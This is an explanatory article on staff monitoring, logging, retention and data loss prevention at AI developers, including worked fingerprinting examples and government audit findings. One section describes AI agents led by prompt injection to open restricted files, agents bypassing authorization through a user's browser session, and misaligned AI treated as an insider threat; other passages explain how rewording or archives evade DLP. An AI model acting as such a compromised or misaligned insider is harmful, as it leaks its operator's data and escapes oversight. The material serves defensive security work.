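# Employee monitoring, behavioral analytics and data loss prevention at AI developers

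## What staff monitoring is and what it must protect

Employee monitoring means recording what staff do on an employer's computers, networks and premises, and searching the records for signs of trouble. Companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have a particular reason to do it because much of what they own is information. A person with a badge and a password can copy it without anything going missing. So they combine monitoring with tools that block or slow the movement of files out of the company.

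Concern about insider threats is fairly new in the AI industry. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), John Carlin, a lawyer and former US Justice Department official, said that people at some smaller companies he had spoken to had not thought about the problem at all. By October 2026 the largest developers were running training sessions on espionage, according to a Wall Street Journal article also published by Mint.

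### The basic terms

An insider is a person with authorized access to a company's systems or premises, such as an employee or contractor. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also counts people who used to have access. The cleaners at OpenAI's offices are insiders too, and Mint reports that OpenAI tells staff to wipe their whiteboards partly for that reason.

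Exfiltration means moving data out of the company's control without authorization. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer who had exfiltrated thousands of pages about the company's AI technology. The US standards agency NIST defines the term more narrowly as "unauthorized transfer of information from a system", and OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025) repeats this definition. It probably doesn't cover information copied from a whiteboard or carried in a researcher's memory.

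Model weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how an AI model behaves, and anyone who copies them can run the model. OpenAI says it keeps them out of the shared repository that holds most of its code, according to a Reuters article carried by NDTV, *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*.

Egress controls and data loss prevention (DLP) are both meant to keep data from leaving an organization. An egress control is a rule or device that limits which data may leave a network, where it may go, and how fast. According to Ferra.ru's *OpenAI усилила меры безопасности на фоне угроз шпионажа*, a second-hand account from a Russian technology site, OpenAI had an egress control by July 2025 that kept internet connections off by default and required approval for each exception. DLP is software that recognizes sensitive data in use or in transit and logs,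 warns about or blocks its movement. At an AI developer, it might stop an engineer from attaching a training script to a private email. Some definitions are broader, and Washington University in St. Louis' *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* uses the term for an organization's whole strategy for preventing data loss.

The other two terms, user activity monitoring and behavioral analytics, concern people. User activity monitoring is recording what an identified person does on company devices and systems. A court filing from October 2026 describes what an OpenAI engineer looked up with an internal AI tool, which is the kind of information this monitoring typically records. Behavioral analytics uses such records to score how far a person's activity departs from their own past activity or from their colleagues'. A researcher at an AI company who has worked on speech models for two years would get a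 high score for opening two hundred documents about chip design in one evening.

### Four things worth stealing

An AI developer holds at least four kinds of thing that a rival or a foreign government might want, and they differ enormously in size. The table gives an example of each, with its transfer time over an ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second. The examples include a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, ten million lines of code at forty characters a line, and three thousand pages of plain text at three thousand characters a page. Real collections vary widely, and images or slides would make the documents larger.

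| What a thief might want | Form and usual size | Time to send the example | Monitoring that can register the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A few huge files, often terabytes | About 44 hours for 2 terabytes | Traffic volume, egress controls, access logs of the weight store |
| Source code | Many small text files, gigabytes or less | About half a minute for 400 megabytes | DLP, software on the laptop, repository logs |
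| Research documents | Pages, slides and messages, megabytes | Under a second for 9 megabytes | DLP, records of who opened what |
| Ideas and conversations | No file | None | Nothing directly, unless someone types them into a company system |

Most public discussion of security at AI developers is about the weights. RAND (2024), a report by the American research institute on how to protect weights, gives two reasons for focusing on them. First, they are the product of all the computing power, data and technical improvements that go into training a leading model. The report cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Second, a thief who has the weights avoids the expense of training. The thief still needs computers to run the model, which is cheap by comparison, and its architecture (the structure of the model before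 training), which it may be possible to infer from the weights.

RAND's other reason is that weights are easier to guard than most of the alternatives. Few people need full read access to them, since most work on a model can go through an interface that doesn't expose the file. Weights can also take up terabytes, and a transfer that large is easy to notice. By contrast, many researchers and engineers need to know the architecture, which is small enough for one engineer to memorize. Training data often comes from public sources or commercial sellers, so the company never had exclusive control of it.

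This argument is partly about what a company can defend, rather than which loss would harm it most. RAND excludes code, architecture and training data from the scope of its report, though it acknowledges that they matter. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios why their theft is a concern. Someone who steals a chip design still needs the resources to build the chip, he said, whereas AI innovations are code that a thief can use quickly. A rival that already has data centers would probably rather have the methods for building the next model than a copy of the last one.

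The size of the weights also protects them less than it seems to. Engineers can store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 and still have a decent model, so RAND advises companies to assume that a thief would do the same. That would shrink the two terabytes in the table to half a terabyte. RAND adds that part of a model, perhaps a quarter, might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities if the model has a mixture-of-experts design, in which separate sub-networks handle different inputs. A quarter would be 125 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Limits on outgoing bandwidth don't prevent someone from copying weights to a memory stick, so it is very important to keep the weights on servers and off laptops.

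Source code presents nearly the opposite problem, because engineers have to copy it to their machines every day to do their work. The download alone therefore gives almost no information, and monitoring has to catch the next step, when the copy goes to a private account or an external drive. Wide reading also doesn't stand out much where access is broad. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters, according to NDTV, that anyone there with access to the code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI responded that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls. The main repository was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred some thieves, but AI agents can now sift through that much material.

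The volume of data leaving the network does not help detect the theft of research documents, because three thousand pages of text take up less space than many video clips. Software on the network has to recognize what the pages contain or where they came from. Records of who opened which document help after a theft, and they are the only evidence left if someone photographs the screen with a phone, since the photograph never passes through a company system. According to the same five people, OpenAI kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a site for storing code, and on the messaging service Slack. The company and one of the five say that it has since restricted access to sensitive work.

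That leaves what people know and say, which is the subject of much of the companies' own training. Mint reports that OpenAI has given its staff a scenario in which a spy, at a San Francisco playground with a child, makes small talk with an employee and keeps asking about work. Other warnings concern offers of money, eavesdroppers in cafes and attempts at seduction, and staff are told to use screen protectors on public transport and leave clothes with the company logo at the office. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. Hardly any of this would show up in a computer log. The Mint article was prompted by the arrest of an OpenAI employee accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room, a case that also concerned speech.

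The reporting is better evidence of what the companies fear than of how often it happens. Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments, told the Journal that for every person caught there are half a dozen others, but he gave no count to support this.

A company can do little to prevent leaks through conversation except limit how many people know the information. OpenAI has done some of this through what City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* calls information tenting, under which only staff formally admitted to a project may see or discuss it. The newspaper reported in 2025 that the system had frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

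### Four purposes and one download

Monitoring can prevent, deter or detect a transfer, or help reconstruct it afterwards. The official US definition in NIST's *user activity monitoring*, written for devices that access government information, includes detection and support for investigations. Companies usually want prevention and deterrence as well, and a tool good for one purpose can be nearly useless for another.

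Suppose an engineer has secretly accepted a job at a rival. At nine on a Thursday evening she copies 300 megabytes of training code to her work laptop, and half an hour later she uploads it to a personal cloud account.

Preventive controls can block the upload at half past nine. DLP software on the laptop recognizes the files as company code and refuses the upload, or an egress control refuses it because nobody has approved that cloud service. Neither would have stopped the copying at nine o'clock, which looks like ordinary work. A company can intervene earlier to protect model weights. RAND recommends that, at the security level it designs against insiders, even authorized users have no direct read access to the weights, so they cannot make a first copy to upload.

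If the company relies on detection, the upload goes through and triggers an alert, because the engineer has never used that cloud service, the hour is unusual for her, and the amount is large. An analyst may get to the alert on Friday morning. The code is gone by then, but the company can close her accounts, call her in and ask a court to order the copy deleted, perhaps before the rival has used it. The same delay would be much worse with weights, because whoever receives them can run the model at once. RAND wants automated detection around the weights to flag jumps in outgoing traffic, long connections and large amounts of output that no human could read.

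Suppose nobody opened the alert, and four months later a former colleague notices something familiar in the rival's product. Investigators go back to the logs to find out which files she copied, when, and where they went. The logs can't recover what was taken, but they can establish how much the company lost, provide evidence for prosecutors, and clear an employee who did nothing wrong. This works only if the records still exist and the engineer had no way to alter them. RAND calls for logs that a system can add to but not edit, and at a higher security level it calls for hardware to enforce this.

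Monitoring can deter an engineer from uploading files if she knows beforehand that the company would have a record of it. For this reason, RAND recommends telling employees that the company monitors their dealings with model weights. It also suggests that signing a statement about the consequences of a breach seems to make people more aware of them.

Monitoring has to be publicized to deter insiders, but secrecy often makes it better at detecting them. For example, RAND suggests using a honeypot, such as a fake copy of the weights on a badly secured server, which sets off an alarm when anyone opens it. It would catch few insiders if everyone knew where it was, and many of the experts RAND consulted think honeypots do not work even when they are secret. A company can get some of both benefits by announcing that it records activity but keeping its alert rules secret. It is very hard to measure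 how much the announcement deters theft, because logs do not record thefts that people decided against.

### Careless, malicious and coerced insiders

The Thursday upload could also have been the work of an engineer who wanted to finish something at home. CISA separates negligent insiders like this one, who know the rule and ignore it, from people who mistype an email address. Careless people have no reason to hide, so they tend to leave a single event under their own name, with the files unaltered. A malicious insider is more likely to leave earlier signs, such as reading outside his own projects, renaming or compressing files, or copying many files shortly before he resigns. Coerced insiders are harder to identify. RAND describes an adversary who persuades someone to copy a single file by making it seem unimportant, then threatens to report them unless they continue. Company systems might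 record only a small lapse followed by ordinary theft, because the threats arrive on a private phone. Rex Booth, chief information security officer of the identity-security company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that when someone uses legitimate credentials, malice is extremely difficult to distinguish from a mistake or a stolen account. Colleagues sometimes notice other signs. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of exfiltration, in which people around them had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases.

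## Recording what staff do on company systems

A company's record of what an employee did is usually spread across several systems, because each one logs only its own part of the event. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer in San Francisco wants the settings for an unreleased model's training run, which are stored in a restricted project. At about 10:15 on a Wednesday morning, she signs in to the company's code repository, opens the file in her browser and saves a copy to her laptop. This takes half a minute and leaves records in four places. The names, numbers and times in the table are invented.

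| System | Time (UTC) | Account | Event | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity system | 17:14:02 | m.lee@company | Signed in to the repository with a security key | Session 7f3, address 10.20.4.17 |
| Code repository | 17:14:31 | mlee-dev | Downloaded run_41.yaml from a restricted project | Session 7f3, request 5521 |
| Cloud audit log | 17:14:31 | repo-server | Read one stored object | Request 5521 |
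| Endpoint agent | 17:14:33 | mlee, laptop 2291 | Browser saved run_41.yaml to the Downloads folder | Address 10.20.4.17 |

The identity system checks passwords and security keys for all of the company's applications. An endpoint agent is monitoring software installed on a laptop, workstation or server, and it need not involve AI. When a repository fetches a file from storage on an engineer's behalf, the cloud audit log can show a server's name instead of the engineer's. According to NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog of security requirements written mainly for US federal systems, when a request passes between organizations, often only the first system to receive it records who made it. Later systems record only that it came from someone authorized.

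All four systems send their records to a central store, where software converts them to a common format. The software then looks up the accounts and the laptop in the staff directory and the device inventory and matches them to one employee number. It uses the session number to link the sign-in to the download, and the request number to link the download to the server's read of the storage. The request number is the only way to trace "repo-server" back to the engineer. The laptop's record has neither number, so the software matches it by address, file name and time.

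Matching by time works only if the clocks agree. If the laptop's clock ran five seconds slow, the file would seem to land on the laptop before the engineer had downloaded it. In *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019), the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) adapts an earlier edition of the NIST catalog to sensitive government systems. The overlays require time stamps good to one second, and systems must compare their clocks with an authoritative source at least every 12 hours. Shared accounts make it harder to match activity to a person. If three administrators all sign in as "admin", an investigator can't use a directory to work out which of them it was.

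### Gaps in each source

| Source | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint agents | Programs run, files opened, copied or renamed, drives plugged in | Personal phones and computers, machines without the software |
| Sign-in records | Account, time, device and address, including failed attempts | Everything after the sign-in, and whether the right person was at the keyboard |
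| Repository logs | Downloads, uploads, changes to permissions | What happens to files already on a laptop |
| Cloud audit logs | Requests to storage, servers and encryption keys | The person behind a service account, and any file reads the company has chosen not to log |
| Network flow records | Addresses, times and amounts of data for each connection | The content, and any traffic that doesn't cross the company's network |
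| Badge readers | Which badge opened which door, and when | People who follow a colleague through the door, and everyone working from home |
| Cameras | Who was in a room | Usually what was on the screen, and anything outside the frame |

The gap in repository logs matters most when an engineer copies a whole repository for daily work. The log records the copy as a single entry, which may cover ten thousand files. If she opens one of those files from her copy the next day, the repository has no record of it. Only the endpoint agent can show which files she read, and it runs on a machine in her possession.

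An organization may choose to leave a similar gap in its cloud logs. NIST gives the example of an organization that can log every file access but does so only in specific circumstances, because the logging could slow its systems down. An AI developer would probably want to log every access to the storage that holds model weights, where legitimate reads should be few.

Combining two sources of records can reveal misuse that neither would show alone. Suppose someone uses an engineer's password at an office workstation at seven in the evening. The sign-in record looks normal, but the badge reader at the exit recorded her leaving at six. ODNI requires agencies to analyze activity logs alongside building-access data because an insider could otherwise use a colleague's account unnoticed. The method is much weaker where people work from home or hold doors open for each other. Cameras mostly help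 once an investigator knows which hour to check.

### Government minimums and company practice

For classified systems, the US government sets a much higher minimum than the records described so far. It comes from Directive 504 (CNSSD 504), which the Committee on National Security Systems issued in 2014. According to NITTF's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* (2017), a one-page summary by the National Insider Threat Task Force, every executive-branch department and agency should have five technical capabilities for monitoring users:

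- Keystroke monitoring, which can pick up text that the user typed and then deleted.
- Full application content, such as the text of emails and chats and the data that a user imports or exports.
- Screen capture.
- File shadowing, which means following a document after its name or location changes.
- Attribution of all of this to a specific user.

In the example, file shadowing would let an investigator follow run_41.yaml after the engineer renamed it holiday.txt and moved it to another folder. Application content would show that she pasted ten lines of it into a chat. Without both, the investigator would know that she had the file but might never learn what she did with it.

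An agency must be able to do these things, but that doesn't mean it does them to everyone all day. ODNI describes a step called focused observation, which may follow when an alert points to a particular person. Each organization has to write a policy on when and how to use this step, and consult lawyers and privacy officials about how it uses its monitoring capabilities.

The NIST catalog is broader and leaves more decisions to the organization. Its audit controls require an organization to choose which types of event to log and to explain why they are enough for investigating an incident later. Each record must show what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. Recording the outcome is useful because ten refused attempts to open restricted files may be more useful to an investigator than one successful attempt. The organization must also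 combine records from different systems into one trail in time order. NIST's August 2025 update did not add or revise any audit controls.

The catalog leaves most of its numbers blank for each organization to fill in, and ODNI's version fills them in for government systems. It requires a record every time someone signs in, fails to sign in, creates, opens, changes or deletes a file, writes to an external drive, prints, or changes a permission. It also suggests logging movements of source code, though in a passage about protecting the supply chain. Logs have to go to a separate system in near real time, partly so that whoever runs the system being logged can't edit them without being noticed.

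AI developers have published little about which of these capabilities they use on their own staff, so what follows is partly inference. Nearly all large developers probably keep sign-in records, repository and cloud logs, and basic endpoint records, because security teams need them to deal with outside hackers and engineers need some of them to find out why a system broke.

Continuous recording of keystrokes and screens is probably rare. NIST expects organizations to turn on this kind of capture in defined situations, such as when they suspect a specific person, because it slows systems and intrudes on privacy. At least one commercial product works similarly. *Proactive Insider Risk Management for the Public Sector* (2024), from the monitoring vendor DTEX, describes software that continuously collects data about every user's sessions, programs, files and windows. The software can also capture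 keystrokes and screens once someone has selected a user for focused observation, and rules can tie capture to a device or an application. This is sales material for government buyers, so it is evidence of the product's capabilities but not of which ones companies use.

Companies have good reasons to limit what they record. Recording every keystroke creates another collection of data worth stealing. ODNI warns that monitoring data may contain passwords and social security numbers, and that even the fact that someone is being monitored could damage their career if it got out.

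Companies may well keep what staff type into a few sensitive applications but not what they type into others. The court filing about an OpenAI engineer's use of an internal AI tool suggests that the company could recover what he had looked up.

### Volume and retention

A company also has to decide how much of this to keep. Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff and each person generates 30,000 events a day: 20,000 from the endpoint agent, 8,000 network connections, 1,900 repository and cloud requests, and 100 sign-ins, door openings and similar events. At one kilobyte per event, that is 30 megabytes per person and 150 gigabytes in total each day. These figures are illustrative, and real ones vary with the settings. They also exclude the servers that train models, which could easily produce more records than the staff do.

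In the table, the second column of figures covers only the 2,000 daily events per person that come from sources other than the endpoint agent and the network. The third covers a 200-kilobyte screen image taken every ten seconds over an eight-hour day. All three are calculated as if every day were a working day, which overstates the totals somewhat.

| Kept for | All events | Sign-ins, repository, cloud and doors only | Screen images |
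|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 13.5 TB | 0.9 TB | 259 TB |
| 1 year | 55 TB | 3.7 TB | 1,051 TB |
| 5 years | 274 TB | 18 TB | 5,256 TB |

A company that can store a few copies of a large model can afford 55 terabytes of disk. The larger cost is often the software that indexes the records for fast searching, since vendors commonly charge by the amount of data. Companies therefore have a reason to keep perhaps 90 days of records searchable and delete the rest or move it to a cheap archive. Screen images, however, take up about 19 times as much space as everything else combined. Keystrokes take up almost no space, so a company that doesn't record them has a reason other than storage.

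Suppose that an engineer copied restricted code to a memory stick on October 7, 2025, and the company found out exactly a year later. If it kept logs for 90 days, its records would go back only to July 9, 2026. The system would have deleted the entry for the memory stick in early January, nine months before the discovery. Investigators would have lost the list of files, the identity of the drive and any sign that a colleague had helped. They would have only evidence stored outside the logs, such as the repository's history of changes, which doesn't record who read what, and the laptop itself, if nobody had wiped it for a new employee.

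One year of retention would only just cover the theft, because the records of it would be the oldest still stored. If the engineer had spent the previous three months reading material outside her own projects, the records of that would already be gone. A company needs to keep records for roughly the longest delay before discovery that it wants to cover, plus the length of the activity leading up to the theft. In this example, that is 15 months.

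NIST lets each organization decide how long to keep records. ODNI sets a minimum of one year for most government information, and five years for intelligence sources and methods and for sensitive compartmented information. Instead of keeping everything for five years, an organization could keep only the smaller set in the table, which would take up about as much space as four months of the full set. Adding endpoint records of copying to external drives would take up very little extra space, because most people rarely copy files that way. This investigation would need those records most.

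NIST warns that logs can reveal personal information, especially logs based on patterns or times of use, and suggests limiting what they record. ODNI wants records to be deleted automatically when their retention period ends.

A retention policy can also fail in practice. ODNI says systems should never overwrite audit data, but tells agencies to let certain servers overwrite their oldest logs if the disk fills up before archiving, because the servers would otherwise crash. Keeping records for a year therefore depends on copying them off each machine in time.

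### Telling a person's actions from an AI agent's

The examples so far assume that a person is using the account. Suppose the engineer hands a task to a coding agent, an AI system that can open files and run commands by itself. It runs under her account, because that takes no setup. While she is at lunch, it opens forty restricted files, and the repository log records each one under her name. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) states that no one can tell from any later log whether a person or an agent was using the person's credentials. That claim is slightly too strong for a laptop, where the endpoint agent may record which program opened a file. If the coding agent runs on a cloud server, there may be no such record.

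If logs don't distinguish an engineer's actions from her agent's, an investigator might accuse her over files she never asked for, because the agent misread the task or obeyed instructions that an outsider hid in a document (prompt injection). A thief could also blame the agent, and the logs couldn't disprove it. NIST's catalog has a requirement for irrefutable evidence that "an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" took an action. A log could arguably meet that wording without showing whether the person or the agent acted.

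*AI Identity* (2026) points out that an agent given the same instruction can do quite different things on different runs, so its behavior can't be used to identify it either.

The usual proposal is to give each agent its own identity. The company registers the agent, gives it a permanent ID and names an employee as its owner. When the engineer assigns a task, the identity system issues a temporary digital pass that lists her as the person who delegated the work and the agent as the one doing it. The pass might allow the agent to read one project for two hours. The repository checks the pass and logs both names, so the entry for run_41.yaml would now show that agent 17 downloaded it on behalf of m.lee.

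*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, calls for agents to use this kind of delegation instead of impersonating users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent should not be able to transfer its credentials. But agents do hand tasks to other agents, and each handover adds a step between the engineer and the action. The sample log record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes IDs for the whole job, the current task and the task that called it, so an investigator can trace the handovers back to the start.

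*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three setups in which a company can identify the agent at fault but not the person responsible. Several people may share the service account that the agent uses, the agent may work for a whole team without any record of whose task it was doing, or the company may never have linked the agent to an owner. The missing task record is a problem for an agent that takes requests from everyone in a team's chat channel. South found no popular protocol that supports agents shared in this way.

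Even a well-designed identity shows who delegated a task but not why. If the engineer told the agent to gather everything about a training run so that she could take it to a rival, the entries would look just like those for an honest request. The company would also have to keep her instructions to the agent, which means recording application content. The scheme also fails if the agent can still use her own account. Some agents control a browser in which the user has already signed in, and South warns that such agents bypass the usual authorization controls.

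Sometimes an agent does something that neither the engineer nor an outsider asked for. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, observe that most US government rules on insider risk define an insider as a person, so programs built on those rules may not cover AI models. They want agencies to monitor models continuously, as agencies already monitor staff on classified networks. An agency could hardly do that if it recorded the models' actions under employees' names.

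*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* holds that mature standards can already close the gaps in attribution, but the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether identity schemes for agents would be effective or practical at scale. Both views are reasonable for different cases. South finds that existing standards work well inside one organization when the agent acts while the user waits, but may fall short when agents work across organizations or run for a long time unattended. So a developer could probably give separate identities now to agents that stay on its own servers, but would have more trouble with agents that access code or messages hosted by another company.

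Official guidance is still being developed. NIST (2026) published a concept paper in February and invited comments on how to identify, authorize and audit AI agents. The proposed project would explore how to trace each action to the agent's identity and then to the human who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, describes the demonstration project as planned.

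## Stopping source code and documents from leaving

Records of an engineer's activity mostly help a company after something has gone wrong. DLP software uses similar information while a file is leaving the company, and it has to work quickly because somebody is waiting for an email to send or a page to load.

Suppose the engineer who downloaded run_41.yaml, the settings file from a restricted project, attaches it to an email to her private address. The company's mail server holds the message while the software works out four things:

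1. The content. The software extracts the text of the attachment, unpacking it first if it is an archive, and finds that it matches a file from a restricted project.
2. The person. The staff directory lists her as a member of that project, so she had a right to the file.
3. The destination. It is a private address at an outside email provider, and nobody has approved it.
4. The policy. The security team has written a rule for restricted files going to unapproved outside addresses, which is to block them.

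The message doesn't go out, the engineer gets a notice explaining why, and an analyst gets an alert. A different file or address could have led to a different result, as in these invented rules:

| Content | Person | Destination | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published paper | Anyone | Anywhere | Allow |
| Internal code | Any engineer | Company repository | Allow and log |
| Internal slides | Project member | Approved partner | Encrypt and log |
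| Internal slides | Anyone | Unapproved outside address | Warn and ask for a reason |
| Restricted settings file | Anyone | Private account | Block and alert |

Encryption protects a file from interception in transit, but the recipient can still read it, so it only makes sense for recipients who are allowed to have the file. Warnings work best on careless people. Microsoft's *Document fingerprinting*, a manual page for its DLP product, describes a setting that lets staff override a warning by giving a business reason. A thief can make up a reason, but the employer then has a record that the thief knew about the rule.

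A company also has to decide what happens to outgoing text when the system that checks it breaks. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway at PayPal that inspects some of the text staff and applications send to AI models. If the inspection can't finish, the gateway doesn't send the text. Sending it anyway would annoy fewer people, but anyone who could crash the inspection could then send whatever they wanted.

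### Recognizing the content

Of the four steps, identifying the content is usually the hardest, and there are several ways to do it.

The simplest way to detect sensitive files is to search for keywords and patterns. A keyword rule might block any file that mentions a project's code name, and a pattern rule looks for text in a fixed format, such as the long keys that programs use to log in to cloud services. Pattern rules can flag harmless text that has the same format. TIGTA's *The First Phase of the Data Loss Prevention Solution Is Working* (2019), an audit of the US tax agency (the IRS) by a Treasury inspector general, reports that rules for finding nine-digit Social Security numbers also matched nine-digit zip codes. Keyword rules can also miss sensitive files, because a thief can replace a code name throughout a document in seconds.

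Exact matching uses a hash function, which turns any input into a short code. The company stores the code for each confidential file and checks the codes of outgoing files against this list. False alarms are very rare, but deleting one comma changes the code, so the edited file no longer matches. Exact matching may be the only option for files without text, such as images. Skyhigh Security's manual page *About Enhanced Index Document Matching (IDM) Fingerprints* says that Skyhigh's product matches such files only as exact copies.

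Document fingerprinting hashes many small overlapping pieces of a document instead of the whole, so it can recognize a partial or edited copy. Leading commercial products commonly used this technique, according to *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* (Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai, 2013).

Classifiers trained on examples of confidential and ordinary documents can flag a new memo that nobody has registered, which fingerprinting can't. According to Shapira and colleagues, these classifiers need a lot of training documents, raise many false alarms, and miss confidential paragraphs inside long, otherwise harmless documents.

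Sensitivity labels let DLP software identify restricted files without reading the text. The author or a program marks a file as restricted, and the software checks the mark. This works for diagrams as well as prose, but people have to label files consistently, and the label disappears when somebody pastes the text into a new file.

Tracking a file's origin is similar to the file shadowing that the US government requires on classified systems. The endpoint agent records that a file came from a restricted repository and applies the same mark to every copy, including renamed and compressed ones, so it can catch a file that a thief has disguised. Tracking stops working when the file passes through a machine without the agent, or when somebody reads it and types out the main points.

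Model weights contain no words, so methods that inspect text can't recognize them.

### A worked fingerprint

Suppose a confidential memo contains the sentence "The new model skips every third layer during the first training stage." Its twelve words form ten overlapping three-word sequences. We can compute a simple hash of each sequence by hand if we number the letters from 1 to 26 and add them up within each word. The hash is the first word's total, plus twice the second's, plus three times the third's. For "the new model", the totals are 33, 42 and 49, so the hash is 33 + 84 + 147 = 264. Real systems use much longer hashes, so two different sequences almost never share one.

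Now suppose that someone changes "first" to "opening" and sends the sentence out.

| Sequence in the memo | Hash | Hash in the edited copy |
|---|---|---|
| the new model | 264 | 264 |
| new model skips | 362 | 362 |
| model skips every | 422 | 422 |
| skips every third | 401 | 401 |
| every third layer | 376 | 376 |
| third layer during | 400 | 400 |
| layer during the | 306 | 306 |
| during the first | 355 | 379 |
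| the first training | 453 | 469 |
| first training stage | 412 | 420 |

Seven of the ten hashes match, so the similarity score is 70 percent. Microsoft lets customers set the matching threshold between 30 and 90 percent of the text, and a threshold of 50 percent would catch this copy. The same number of edits lowers the score less in a longer document. A 1,000-word memo has 998 sequences, and changing 20 words breaks at most 60 of them, so the score is still at least about 94 percent.

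Suppose instead that the thief writes, "It leaves out one layer in three at the start of training." This sentence contains none of the ten sequences, so it scores zero, but a rival would learn the same thing from it.

A percentage also works badly for excerpts. Someone who copies one 50-word paragraph from a 5,000-word report takes about 1 percent of its sequences. Shapira and colleagues count the matching hashes instead. They discard any sequence that also appears in ordinary documents, so a standard email signature doesn't set off an alert.

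They also tried to make fingerprints still match text after it was reworded, by letting each sequence skip some words and then sorting the rest alphabetically. They tested this on 377 "confidential" book passages that paid workers had reworded, mixed in with 2,659 other reworded passages. They measured accuracy as roughly the chance that a random confidential passage would score higher than a random other one, so guessing would get 0.5. The new method got 0.99, compared with 0.92 for ordinary fingerprints using two-word sequences and 0.78 for those using four-word ones. But it ran at about an eighth of the speed and stored around 46 times as many hashes.

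So fingerprinting detects reworded text better than the zero in the example suggests, probably because people who reword a passage leave a few short phrases unchanged. But the experiment is from 2013 and used extracts from books. A language model can now reword a document more thoroughly in a few seconds, and a thief can ask it to avoid every phrase in the original.

### Where the check happens

A company can run these checks in several places, but encryption limits the ones made on the network. Most websites encrypt their connections, so equipment between the laptop and the website can record the address and the amount of data but can't read the content. A company can set its laptops to trust a gateway that decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again, but some programs won't connect through one.

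| Enforcement point | What it can check | What encryption hides from it | Other gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the laptop | Copying to drives, printing, pasting, uploads | Little, because it can read files before encryption | Personal devices |
| Browser extension | Text and files going into web pages | Little, for the same reason | Other browsers and programs |
| Email server | Messages and attachments | Messages that the sender's own software encrypted | Private webmail |
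| Cloud service | Files stored or shared in that service | Files that the user encrypted before uploading | Every other service |
| Network gateway | Traffic that crosses the company's network | Content of encrypted connections, unless the gateway decrypts them | Memory sticks, laptops on other networks |

A password-protected archive is a problem at all of these points. The laptop software may have recorded which files went into it, but the other tools can't identify the files inside. A company can block every archive it can't open, but this also stops some legitimate ones.

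A company can also scan stored files for restricted documents in folders that too many people can open, then move those documents before anyone takes them.

Covering all of these routes can take years. The IRS began its DLP project in 2010, and the part that checks outgoing email and web traffic went live in 2015. In 2019 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that the parts for laptops and stored files were still not running, so the system did not cover copying to memory sticks. TIGTA attributed the delay to technical work, weak project management and negotiations with the staff union.

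### What auditors found

Independent tests of DLP are scarce, and the most useful ones come from US government auditors. For the 2019 audit, an IRS employee tested 12 rules by trying to send 30 emails with made-up personal data to an outside address. The software blocked them as expected, though the auditors gave no count and accepted that some emails might get through for good reasons. The emails were ordinary and unencrypted, like those a careless employee might send.

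Five years later the auditors tried to get around the software. By then an IRS contractor had stolen the tax records of thousands of the wealthiest Americans and given them to a news organization. TIGTA's *Actions Need to Be Taken to Improve the Data Loss Prevention Solution* (2024) reports that the software stopped some attempts to take out simulated taxpayer data, but the auditors got data out by other routes and read it on a personal device. The published version blacks out those routes. The auditors concluded that the rules needed to be stricter to prevent deliberate theft, and the government's oversight website lists that recommendation as open.

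The two audits tested different things, so their results can't be fairly compared. They do suggest that a DLP system can work well against accidental leaks and still fail to stop a determined person. Neither audit measured how often real employees get around the software.

Recognizing a file also does little good if nobody follows up. The FDIC Office of Audits and Evaluations' *The FDIC’s Process for Identifying and Reporting Major Information Security Incidents* (2016) reports that the DLP tool at the FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, flagged 604,178 events in six months, and that staff passed 91 of them on for investigation. Most of the events got no review, so these figures don't measure the tool's accuracy. One person was responsible for all 389,338 events involving memory sticks and other removable media, and looked only at people who had recently left the agency.

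One of those people had copied more than 1,200 sensitive documents to a memory stick on two days in September 2015 and on their last day of work in October. The tool flagged the copying but didn't stop it. The reviewer reported the copying eight days after the employee left, and the agency got the stick back in December. A later examination found signs that someone had opened it in the meantime.

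The FDIC then banned most copying to removable media. By the end of June 2016, only 6 percent of network accounts could still do it. When few people need a particular way of moving files, banning it is probably more effective than getting better at recognizing sensitive files, because nobody has to judge each file.

### Source code

Source code is harder to protect than the personal and financial records in these audits, partly because engineers routinely download it. A company therefore has to restrict where the code goes next. Most engineers use a program called Git, which copies whole repositories between machines. A rule on the laptop can allow Git to send code only to the company's own servers. A browser extension can't enforce this, because Git usually runs outside the browser.

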